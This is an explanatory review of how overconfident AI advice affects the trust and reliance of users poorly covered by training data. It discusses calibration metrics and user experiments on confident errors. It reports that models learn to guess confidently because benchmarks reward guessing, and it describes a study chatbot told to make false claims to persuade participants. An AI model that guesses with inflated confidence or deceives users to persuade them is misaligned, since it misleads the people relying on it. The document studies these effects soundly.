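# Miscalibrated AI Advice and the Trust of Underrepresented Users

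## Calibration, training data and trust

An advisory system is software that recommends an answer or an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. Examples include chatbots that answer health questions, programs that read medical images, apps that tell farmers when to plant and services that suggest what to watch next. Most current systems learn patterns from text, images, recordings or records of past choices that developers collect, and then apply those patterns to new cases. The quality of the advice a person receives therefore depends on how much of the data resembles their case.

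An underrepresented user is a person whose language, speech, body, place or tastes appear rarely in a system's training data. Even a very large population can be underrepresented in this sense. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how language models (the programs behind chatbots) handle rare facts, reports that models trained mostly on English make more errors in Swahili and Burmese, which tens of millions of people speak.

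Skin cancer is the standard example in medicine. Dermatologists grade skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I, the palest, to type VI, the darkest. The review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* lists a 2025 test of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The model was significantly less accurate at recognising melanoma on types III to VI than on lighter skin. The shortage of images of darker skin also makes models harder to check. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) audited melanoma detectors on 603 images from a New York cancer centre, but had too few images of types IV to VI and limited its skin-colour analysis to types I and II.

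Users can be underrepresented in training data because of their location or their tastes. A farmer who works a hillside with no weather station nearby is underrepresented if a forecasting app learned only from stations on a plain. Similarly, a music service may base its suggestions on listeners with similar histories, but someone who listens mostly to one regional folk style has few such listeners to match.

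### Calibration and the average that conceals a gap

Confidence is how sure a system claims or appears to be, either through a number ("80% sure") or through its wording. Calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), a study of language models in 16 African languages, gives the usual interpretation that about 80% of a calibrated system's answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Overconfidence is stated confidence that is higher than the share of right answers, and a confident error is a wrong answer given with high confidence.

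The common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps so that fuller bins count for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

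Here $B_m$ is a bin, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in it and $n$ the number of answers in all. Zero means perfect calibration.

Overall calibration error can be zero even when a whole group of users gets badly miscalibrated advice. For example, a system might give 1,000 answers, all with 80% confidence, of which 900 go to users whose cases are common in the training data and 100 go to underrepresented users.

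| Users | Answers | Right answers | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered | 900 | 756 | 80% | 84% | 4 points too low |
| Underrepresented | 100 | 44 | 80% | 44% | 36 points too high |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% | none |

Every answer carries the same confidence, so all of them fall into one bin with 80% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the expected calibration error is zero. The system is underconfident by 4 points on 900 answers and overconfident by 36 points on the other 100, and these errors cancel (900 × 4 = 100 × 36). Computing the gap separately for each group and then averaging by size gives 7.2 points. This average detects the miscalibration, but it is only a fifth of the gap that underrepresented users face, because they supply only a tenth of the answers.

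Real data show a milder version of this pattern. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports how a standard prediction program performed on survey respondents in twelve groups by ethnicity and education. Its mean confidence ranged only from 56% to 58% across the groups, while its accuracy ranged from 55% for the best-served group to 44% for Hispanic respondents with a college degree. The program was overconfident for all twelve groups, by 2 to 12 points, so the errors did not cancel out as neatly as in the table above. Still, a reader who saw only the confidence figures could not have told the groups apart.

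The obvious repair is to require calibration within each group as well as overall, at every level of confidence. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) formally treats this requirement, called multicalibration. It is hard to verify for underrepresented groups, where it matters most, because they often have few answers to check. An observed accuracy of 44% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way with 100 answers, and about 30 points with 10. Evaluators also have to decide which groups to check, unless they use a test that searches for miscalibrated subgroups without a predefined list. Dominique and colleagues used such a test and concluded that leading entries from a 2020 melanoma-detection contest often overstated risk on new data. Even this kind of test cannot find a problem among patients whose images nobody collected.

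### Why thin data lowers accuracy more than confidence

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* reports that models make more errors as facts become rarer, but their confidence does not fall in proportion. If it did, underrepresented users would still get worse advice, but with fair warning.

The loss of accuracy is the easier half to explain. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a system can learn them only from data that contains them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that, right after its initial training on a large body of text, a language model should get wrong at least the share of such facts that appeared exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Local place names, minor crop varieties and the dosing habits of a small clinic are plausibly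 facts of this kind.

It is less clear why confidence stays high, and several causes probably act together. One may be that a model lacking a fact often gives a more familiar answer, which raises its confidence. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six language models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. When ChatGPT was wrong, roughly 40% to 70% of its answers, depending on the subject, named something better known than the truth, such as a more famous director. On films and songs, wrong answers tended to carry higher confidence if they often appeared alongside the subject of the question in Wikipedia, but this pattern did not hold for basketball players. These are correlations, and Wikipedia only stands in for the models' actual training data. However, adjusting confidence for popularity lowered the mean for wrong answers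 across all models and subjects from 0.765 to 0.254, which supports the explanation.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, came closer to finding a cause by training models from scratch on artificial data. They made one pattern between 2 and 100 times as frequent as a similar one and counted how often the model gave the common pattern's answer to the rare pattern's question. The rate of this error, relative to correct recall of the common pattern, rose with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. Larger models made the error more often. In their everyday example, a model was asked to name a famous singer in North Korea and answered Kim Jong Un. The equivalent for an underrepresented user would be fluent, confident advice that suits the majority.

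Test scoring also encourages models to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that sometimes answers "I don't know", so developers who tune for test scores produce models that guess.

There is also a statistical reason, which applies to forecasts and image classifiers as much as to chatbots. If the system in the worked example can't tell its two groups of users apart, the best single confidence it can attach to all 1,000 answers is 80%. To learn to attach 44% confidence to some users' answers, it needs enough examples of those users, with known outcomes, to show that their cases turn out differently, and thin data has too few of them.

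*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports that the calibration error of a 32-billion-parameter language model, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.42 when diagnosing less rare diseases to 0.73 for ultra-rare ones. Language models without outside reference material ranked the correct ultra-rare disease first in at most 5% of cases, so an error of 0.73 means that confidence stayed high while almost every answer was wrong.

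### Trust, reliance and continued use

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system. Researchers measure it with ratings or with bets on the system's answers. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) emphasizes risk, describing trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance means following the system's advice, whether or not the user reports trusting it. Continued use means returning to the system. For example, a nurse may open an app every morning because her employer requires it, but trust it little and follow only half of its recommendations.

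Most designers hope that trust and appropriate reliance go together, and sometimes they do. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the expectation that people with little trust in an assistant will disregard more of its correct advice and people with much trust will accept more of its wrong advice. But Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that researchers cannot tell from trust measurements whether people rely on the right advice. One user may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, while another may distrust it but have no alternative.

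*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of mismatch between trust and use in interviews with eight computer science graduate students, who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. They used the chatbot despite doubting its accuracy, because it was available at two in the morning and nobody would judge them. Eight people are too few to establish how common this is, but two larger surveys also found AI use rising without a rise in trust. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 American adults, found that the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in a year, while the share who thought they could trust AI information most or almost all of the time stayed near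 21%. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports rising use and falling trust among more than 49,000 software developers.

The students, the developers and most of the poll's respondents are probably well represented in the training data. Evidence from them shows that usage figures are a poor proxy for trust. Applying that finding to a farmer or a patient who speaks a low-data language is an inference, but a reasonable one, because people with fewer other sources of advice have more reason to keep using a system they doubt.

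*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) follows the human-factors researchers Lee and See in defining overtrust as confidence that a system does not merit, undertrust as the rejection of a reliable system, and calibrated trust as confidence that matches what the system can do. The corresponding behaviours are overreliance, or following wrong advice, and under-reliance, or rejecting right advice. In the worked example, an underrepresented user who believes the 80% figure and follows all the advice acts on 56 wrong answers in every 100. One who gives up on the system avoids those but loses 44 right answers. Which is worse depends on what the advice is about, such as a song or a drug dose.

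Feedback on whether a piece of advice was right would let such a user find the middle. Trust can fall after a confident error only if the user learns that it was an error. A listener knows within seconds whether they like a song, but a farmer may have to wait until harvest to judge advice, and even then the weather may explain the yield as well as the advice does. Many patients never learn whether the advice they received was right.

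In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied people who depend on advice they often cannot check for themselves. The 157 participants planned a course schedule with a human adviser, and in some cases an AI assistant checked the work. When the adviser visibly missed an invalid course, participants trusted the adviser less and were less willing to consult that person again, even though they all ended up with a correct schedule.

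### Stated uncertainty, abstention and deferral

Designers have three main remedies for confident errors. With stated uncertainty, the system gives a number or phrase for how likely each answer is to be right. With abstention, it declines to answer when it is not sure enough. With deferral, it passes the question to a human who may know better, ideally a local expert who knows the user's setting, such as a nurse, an experienced farmer or an agent of an extension service (a public or charitable service that gives farmers technical advice).

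An AI's stated confidence needs to be calibrated for the user's own group. In the worked example, a label of "80% sure" does an underrepresented user more harm than no label. Relabelling those answers "44% sure" would fix the calibration if someone has measured that figure and the system can recognise which users it applies to. The user must then understand the label and act on it. Pal and colleagues doubt that people who use a system for its convenience will do so, since a warning may lower their trust without reducing their reliance.

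A correct label of 44% still doesn't show which answers are right. To abstain on the wrong ones, a model needs confidence scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. Grimbly gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its calibration error is near zero, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to withhold.

Even with perfect ranking, a system that must meet an accuracy target may be able to answer only some of the questions. *One Score, Two Decisions* gives the maximum fraction as $p/\tau$, where $p$ is the share of all its answers that are right and $\tau$ is the accuracy required of the answers it gives. In the worked example, a system required to be 80% accurate can still answer all 900 questions from well-covered users, but at most 55 in 100 from underrepresented users (0.44/0.80). Errors in the ranking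 lower this limit, and they can be severe. On ultra-rare diseases, the 32-billion-parameter model's stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probabilities that the same model assigned to its own words did so only 36% of the time, so a threshold on those probabilities would have tended to keep wrong answers and withhold right ones.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, used five image and text datasets to test abstention, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. Average accuracy rose on every dataset as the models answered fewer questions, but groups that the models already served well benefited disproportionately. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the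 worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In a test on photographs of faces, accuracy fell for the worst-served group because the model's errors there were among its most confident predictions. The groups in these tests were mostly combinations of a correct answer and a misleading cue, such as lung patients without the chest tube that usually accompanies their condition, so the result applies to underrepresented people only by analogy. When the researchers first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, abstention helped every group, but that training required group labels, which developers often lack. Even when abstention works, users whose questions the model declines are left without an answer.

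Deferral answers that objection but still needs good ranking, because a system that cannot recognise its own likely errors will pass on the wrong questions. It also needs a human who knows more than the system does and has time to reply. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* calls this a bottleneck, since few people hold rare knowledge. The user must also be willing to be referred to a person, which the students who hid from their teaching assistants were not. In the course-planning experiment, participants rated the human adviser lower for mistakes but did not trust the AI assistant more for catching them, so a nurse or extension agent who takes over a system's hardest questions may also be blamed for wrong answers.

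## Trust after five confident errors in a betting experiment

To measure how confident errors affect trust, researchers have to follow the same people before, during and after the errors. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) did this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. They recruited 297 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and divided them into nine groups of 27 to 40.

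### The game

For each of 60 questions, each participant saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and immediately learned whether the AI had been right and how much they had won or lost.

A program, not a real AI, drew the answers and confidence figures according to fixed rules. ChatGPT wrote the questions, which were about invented things, such as a painting discovered in a hidden vault. The researchers had first tried real trivia questions, but some participants looked up the answers to win more money. With invented questions, the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

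The program's ordinary answers were right 70% of the time. Right answers had a confidence between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%. A participant who accepted every answer above 45% and rejected the rest would judge correctly about 91% of the time. Every answer with a confidence above 55% was right, so the answers were not calibrated in the strict sense, although the researchers call them calibrated. These figures imply an expected calibration error of about 0.27. Confidence was still a dependable signal, since right answers tended to have higher confidence.

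Confident errors were wrong answers shown with a confidence between 70% and 100%. The main test group saw 10 ordinary answers, then 5 confident errors, then 45 more ordinary answers. The control group saw 60 ordinary answers.

At the first confident error, participants bet about 8 cents on average, and only 20% judged the answer correctly. Over the experiment, the test group bet an average of 5 cents and made correct judgements 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. In case the groups had differed from the start, the researchers also compared each participant's later bets with their earlier ones. By that measure, the errors lowered bets by 1.4 cents.

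Participants could bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong, so a small bet showed doubt that the confidence figure was informative, rather than an expectation that the answer was wrong. This is still a loss of trust as the previous section defined it, because participants had only that figure to rely on. It also cost them money, as the test group earned 4.0 cents per question after the errors and the control group 5.2.

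Another group saw five correct answers with a confidence of only 10% to 40%. These participants also lowered their bets, but by much less than those who saw confident errors. Their earnings still fell to 4.2 cents per question, almost as low as after confident errors.

### How many errors it takes

Dhuliawala and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1, 3, 7 and 9 confident errors. The table shows each group's results after the errors. The change in bets is relative to each participant's own earlier bets, and earnings are counted from question 19 to the end.

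| Confident errors | Change in bets | Average bet up to question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | −0.5¢ | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
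| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets (p = 0.24), but three or more did. The drop was largest after five errors and no larger after seven or nine, but with about 30 people in each group, the exact order may be due to chance. The three-error group earned slightly more than the one-error group. The data support the claim that five errors are enough to lower trust for the rest of a session, but they can't show that trust is lowest after five.

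Participants' judgement kept getting worse with more errors, even after their bets had levelled off. Up to question 40, those who had seen nine errors bet about as much as those who had seen five, but they judged only 72% of answers correctly.

Participants recovered only partly, and more in their judgement than in their bets. After question 40, the nine-error group judged 84% of answers correctly and the five-error group 90%, close to the control group's 92%. Bets hardly changed, and every group that had seen three or more errors still bet 0.9 to 1.5 cents less than the control group, even after at least 20 ordinary answers in a row.

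The five-error group had largely relearned when to believe the system, but their cautious betting still reduced their earnings. A correct judgement won as much as a wrong one lost, so anyone more than 50% sure would earn the most on average by betting the full 10 cents. With 90% of judgements correct, each cent bet earned about 0.8 cents. By betting 5.3 cents rather than the control group's 6.8, the five-error group gave up roughly 1.2 cents per question.

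Dhuliawala and colleagues also trained small statistical models to predict each participant's next bet. A model given only the confidence figure was off by 2.9 cents on average, barely better than the 3.2 cents of a model that always predicted the same amount. A model of the same type that was also given the participant's history was off by 2.0 cents. The most useful input was the participant's average bet so far. Two people who see the same "80% sure" may therefore treat it very differently if one has seen more errors, and underrepresented users will usually have seen more.

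### Distrust that spreads from maths to trivia

The training data of general-purpose systems cover some kinds of question better than others. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether confident errors on one kind of question make people distrust a system only on that kind. They mixed maths and trivia questions and labelled each one. The confident errors were only in maths for one group of 31 people and only in trivia for another group of 31.

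With the two groups pooled, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the kind of question that had contained the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other kind. Both drops were statistically significant. Participants distinguished between the two kinds, but only slightly, betting an average of 5.0 cents on the affected kind and 5.4 cents on the unaffected kind.

A farmer might use one chatbot to draft letters to her children's school and to ask about a local sorghum variety. The chatbot writes good letters but is often confidently wrong about the sorghum, which hardly appears in its training data. If she reacts as the participants did, its errors about sorghum will lower her trust in its letters by more than half as much as they lower her trust in its sorghum answers, and she may stop using it for letters even though it writes them well. She may also keep trusting it too much about sorghum. That did no lasting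 harm in the game because the errors stopped after a few questions, but the chatbot would keep making errors about sorghum.

She would also have a harder task than the participants, because nobody tells her which of her questions the system covers well, and the boundary may run between two crops that seem alike to her. A user whose questions are all well covered rarely meets this problem, so two people could trust the same system's letters to different degrees only because one of them also asks about sorghum. This is an inference from 62 online participants and two school-like subjects, but the mechanism doesn't depend on which subjects were used.

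*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. If that holds outside the laboratory, a speech assistant that keeps mishearing someone could put them off a medical app that would have worked well for them.

### People who learned to correct for an overconfident system

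Li and Steyvers (2026) reached a more hopeful result in *Learning to Trust*. Each of their 200 Prolific participants completed 50 rounds. In each round, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so again the only useful clue was the AI's confidence. The AI was right half the time.

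For one group, the AI was consistently overconfident, so the best rule was to accept its answer only when its confidence was above about 75%. In the first ten trials, participants judged correctly 55% of the time, little better than chance, and accepted 62% of the wrong answers. In the last ten, they judged correctly 87% of the time and accepted 19% of the wrong answers. Participants whose AI was underconfident did about as well, and their accuracy rose from 62% to 88%.

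Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model that has two changing quantities:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $c$ is the AI's stated confidence and $v$ is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. Baseline trust, $b$, raises or lowers this estimate at every level of confidence. Sensitivity, $w$, is how strongly the estimate responds to a change in stated confidence. After each piece of feedback, the model adjusts $b$ and $w$ in proportion to how wrong the estimate was.

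With the overconfident AI, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose from roughly 0.5 to about 2.8. Based on these averages, the formula predicts that a typical participant treated an answer with 50% confidence as about 65% likely to be right at the start and about 13% likely by the end. For an answer with 90% confidence, the participant's estimate rose from about 85% to about 99%. A single trust rating could not have captured both the loss of trust in the AI's doubtful answers and the increased trust in its most confident ones.

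Li and Steyvers reversed the confidence figures for another group, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. These participants improved only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them never learned to judge well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

### Why recovery was quick in one experiment and slow in the other

Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. In the dot experiment, Li and Steyvers counted correct judgements and paid a flat cent for each. Correct judgements also largely recovered in the betting game, but the amount people were willing to stake stayed low. The dot experiment had no stakes, but its participants' baseline trust in the overconfident AI also fell and did not recover.

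The errors also followed different patterns. The overconfident AI in the dot experiment behaved the same way throughout, so participants who found the right threshold could keep using it. In the betting game, participants learned from ten ordinary answers that high confidence meant a right answer. The next five answers were wrong but had the highest confidence figures participants had seen, and then the old pattern returned without notice. No single threshold fitted all three stages, and participants had no way to know whether the errors would come back. Betting less was a sensible response, even if it turned out to be costly.

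Timing probably matters too. The AI in the betting experiment had a good record before its errors, while the AI in the dot experiment was wrong half the time from the beginning. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied the timing directly in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They asked 364 online participants to act as military operators or social media moderators and review 14 images that an AI had classified. Most participants saw one false alarm, at the start, at the end or at a random point. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. Only the military setting showed significant differences between individual conditions. Some participants who saw an error first wrote that the later correct answers had changed their minds. But everyone rated their trust right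 after the last image, so participants who saw the error last had no time to regain trust.

Underrepresented users could learn to discount a system's confidence, as the dot participants did, if it is too high on their questions but still higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This was easy in the dot experiment because the confidence figures separated right from wrong so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of answers correctly. Real scores on thinly covered cases can be far worse, like the word probabilities that tended to favour wrong answers on ultra-rare diseases. Users of those scores would be closer to the reversed condition, where almost half of the participants failed.

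Participants in both experiments also learned the truth after every answer. Without this feedback, a model that had always been wrong persuaded people as well as one that had always been right, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

### Telling users that the system is overconfident

If experience teaches people too slowly, a designer could warn them. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 252 Prolific participants, all of whom spoke English as a first language. Participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's suggestion and its confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

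In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without feedback. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, and the group as a whole rated their trust in it no lower than participants with the calibrated AI did. They also followed wrong suggestions more often, with a misuse rate of 41% compared with 28%. The overconfident AI raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the calibrated AI.

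In the second experiment, the researchers told participants before the practice round whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback on each practice photograph. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence. Trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, and the misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%. But participants also rejected more of its correct suggestions, and their accuracy gain of 8 points was not significantly larger than without the warning. They came to doubt the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures, although the answers were as accurate as before.

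The dot experiment suggests one reason the support did so little. Ten trials were not enough there either, and participants needed several dozen to learn how much to discount each figure. People who are warned that a system is overconfident learn to trust it less, but not which of its answers to trust less. The overconfident AI's figures in the photograph task also stayed within 15 points of 80%, so participants had little variation to learn from.

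### Calibrated scores as a remedy

An alternative is to correct the confidence scores before users see them. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from scores that matched the accuracy of the advice. Its 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence and was right for 10 of the 20 puzzles. The label fitted the advice on eight puzzles (right with high confidence, or wrong with low) and did not fit it on seven. Confidence was medium on the other five.

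Advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence label was reliable and by 2 points when the label was misleading. Participants with misleading labels gave up correct answers for wrong advice more often, and they were also far more likely to reject correct advice. Yet they rated the advice as only slightly less useful, at 2.09 against 2.21 on a four-point scale. The rating depended more on whether the label showed high confidence (2.48) or low confidence (1.87).

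The size of the benefit is uncertain. Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with misleading labels may have been harder. Fregosi and colleagues also discuss a conflicting 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which making an AI seem more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions. Dhuliawala and colleagues reply that this experiment did not follow the effect over time. Exaggerated confidence may help with a single decision and still damage trust once users have seen enough confident errors.

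However, calibrated numbers do not guarantee a change in trust. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with rain forecasts and loan decisions. In the rain experiment, 150 American online workers saw forecasts from one of five versions of a system and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Standard recalibration cut the forecasting program's calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but workers' reported trust did not differ between versions, and recalibration alone did not bring their decisions closer to the forecasts.

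A further adjustment for the way people read probabilities did help. Psychologists have found that people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people treat "90%" as though it meant 80%, the adjusted system displays 90% when the true chance is 80%. This creates a dilemma, because the figure that works best on people is no longer calibrated. The strength of the adjustment also came from data on American respondents, and Nizri and colleagues note that it can vary with culture. A designer who applied it to users elsewhere would be correcting for the way Americans misread probabilities.

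Explanations may repair trust when numbers don't. *Adjust for Trust* measured trust after every question in experiments with laypeople and doctors from Britain and the United States. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Showing the AI's reasons only when trust had fallen below 5 out of 10 reduced such rejections by 13% to 31% across the settings, and laypeople with an overconfident AI benefited most. Always showing the reasons worked less well and made the doctors less accurate. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a smaller study of 38 people, found that trust in a robot that had let them down returned almost to its earlier level if the robot explained itself, but only partly if it did not.

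Overconfident scores may also affect users' trust in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. An underrepresented user who knows their own case better than the system does could come to doubt that knowledge.

### What the betting game leaves out

None of these experiments compared well-covered users with underrepresented ones. The participants were mostly paid online workers, many recruited as fluent English speakers, and 75% of Freel and colleagues' sample was white. The results show how people in general respond to confident errors, so any conclusion about underrepresented users is an inference.

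Dhuliawala and colleagues used invented questions, so participants could not draw on knowledge of the subject, as a farmer or nurse usually can. A user with that knowledge might spot a wrong answer without feedback, then trust the system less or simply ignore that answer. The game also took less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that trust and distrust may be weaker when days pass between uses. The stakes were a few cents, equal for gains and losses, whereas the harm from a wrong drug dose far outweighs the time saved by a right one.

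The biggest difference between the game and the previous section's worked example is that the errors in the game stopped. After the five confident errors, players saw 45 answers on which every confidence above 55% was justified, yet their bets stayed low. The underrepresented users in the worked example would, on average, see their fifth confident error by about the ninth question, and the errors would continue.

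## Trust in chatbots that are always wrong

The errors in the betting game stopped after a few questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Cameron Jones and four colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments on errors that continue. In the basic design, participants discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot that was right every time, half the time or never. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

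### How the researchers measured persuasion

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the water. The level goes down, but only 19% of the 90 students who tried the questions beforehand got this right. Across all 30 questions, those 90 students scored 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

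The researchers then chose five questions for each participant to discuss. The first four were the two the participant had most confidently got right and the two they had most confidently got wrong. People learn a lot about an adviser who contradicts them on something they feel sure about, once they find out who was right. The fifth question tested persuasion. In Experiments 1 and 2, it was one the participant had been especially unsure about.

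The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had instructions to argue for an assigned answer and to make false claims if that helped. It agreed with the participant on two of the first four questions, disagreed on the other two, and always disagreed on the fifth. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct. The chatbot succeeded if the participant switched to its answer.

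People sometimes switch without any persuasion, especially when they are unsure. The researchers therefore compared the results with a chance rate:

$$\text{chance of switching} = \frac{1-c}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the participant's confidence before the conversation, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. Someone who is guessing would switch half the time, and someone who is certain would never switch. In Experiment 1, average confidence on the fifth question was 21%, which gives a chance rate of about 40%.

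### Reliance with and without feedback

In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students from one American university got feedback after every conversation. On the fifth question, 95% switched to the chatbot's answer if it had been right on the first four, 80% if it had been right on half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong on all four.

Students with the always-wrong chatbot noticed its errors. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, and the share who switched answers when it disagreed with them fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth. The share rose again on the fifth, probably because the students were much less sure of their own answers. They had been 91% sure, on average, of their answers to the first four questions. Across all three groups, the conversation about the fifth question raised average confidence from 21% to 76%, while the share of right answers fell from 51%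 to 47%.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a paper on how people learn from feedback about AI, distinguishes three ways feedback can fail. Feedback may leave a person's stated belief about the AI unchanged, change it too little, or change it without changing how much the person relies on the AI. The students in Experiment 1 came closest to the third, since most of them followed a chatbot they had learned to call unreliable.

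Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but gave them no feedback. The chatbot's record no longer made a difference on the fifth question, where 90% of students switched if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong.

These students noticed some of the errors. They rated the always-right chatbot as wrong less often than the other two. On the first four questions, where they felt sure of their answers, they also resisted false arguments more than true ones. But they did not carry this resistance over to the fifth question. The researchers suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

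Experiment 3 tested whether the chatbot could also talk people out of something they knew. For each of 420 students, the fifth question was the one they had most confidently answered correctly. They were 95% sure on average, which puts the chance rate at about 3%. The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, and gave half of them a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The hint named an answer without giving reasons. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

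| Form of advice | Feedback | Advice right on the first four questions | Advice wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded 48% of students and the always-right one 38%. With 39 to 61 students in each group, that difference may be due to chance. The large gap between 67% and 21% appeared only with feedback. Only students who had seen feedback confirm four of the chatbot's errors switched at rates that were not significantly above chance.

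Feedback also made the always-right chatbot more persuasive (67% compared with 38%). This was harmful here, because the chatbot's record was perfect until it argued for a wrong answer. An underrepresented user could easily meet the same sequence if a chatbot correctly answered four common questions that the user could check, then gave confident but wrong advice about a local crop or a rare condition. These students trusted a chatbot too much because of its earlier correct answers, whereas the maths and trivia players in Section 2 lost trust in a whole system because of errors on one subject.

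### One-line hints and human advisers

The hints were much less persuasive than conversations, at 17% compared with 42% across all groups. A good record also increased reliance on hints, and the size of its effect did not differ significantly between hints and conversations. People may learn whether an adviser's answers are a good or bad clue, as they would with any indicator, while the chatbot's arguments make it more persuasive whatever its record.

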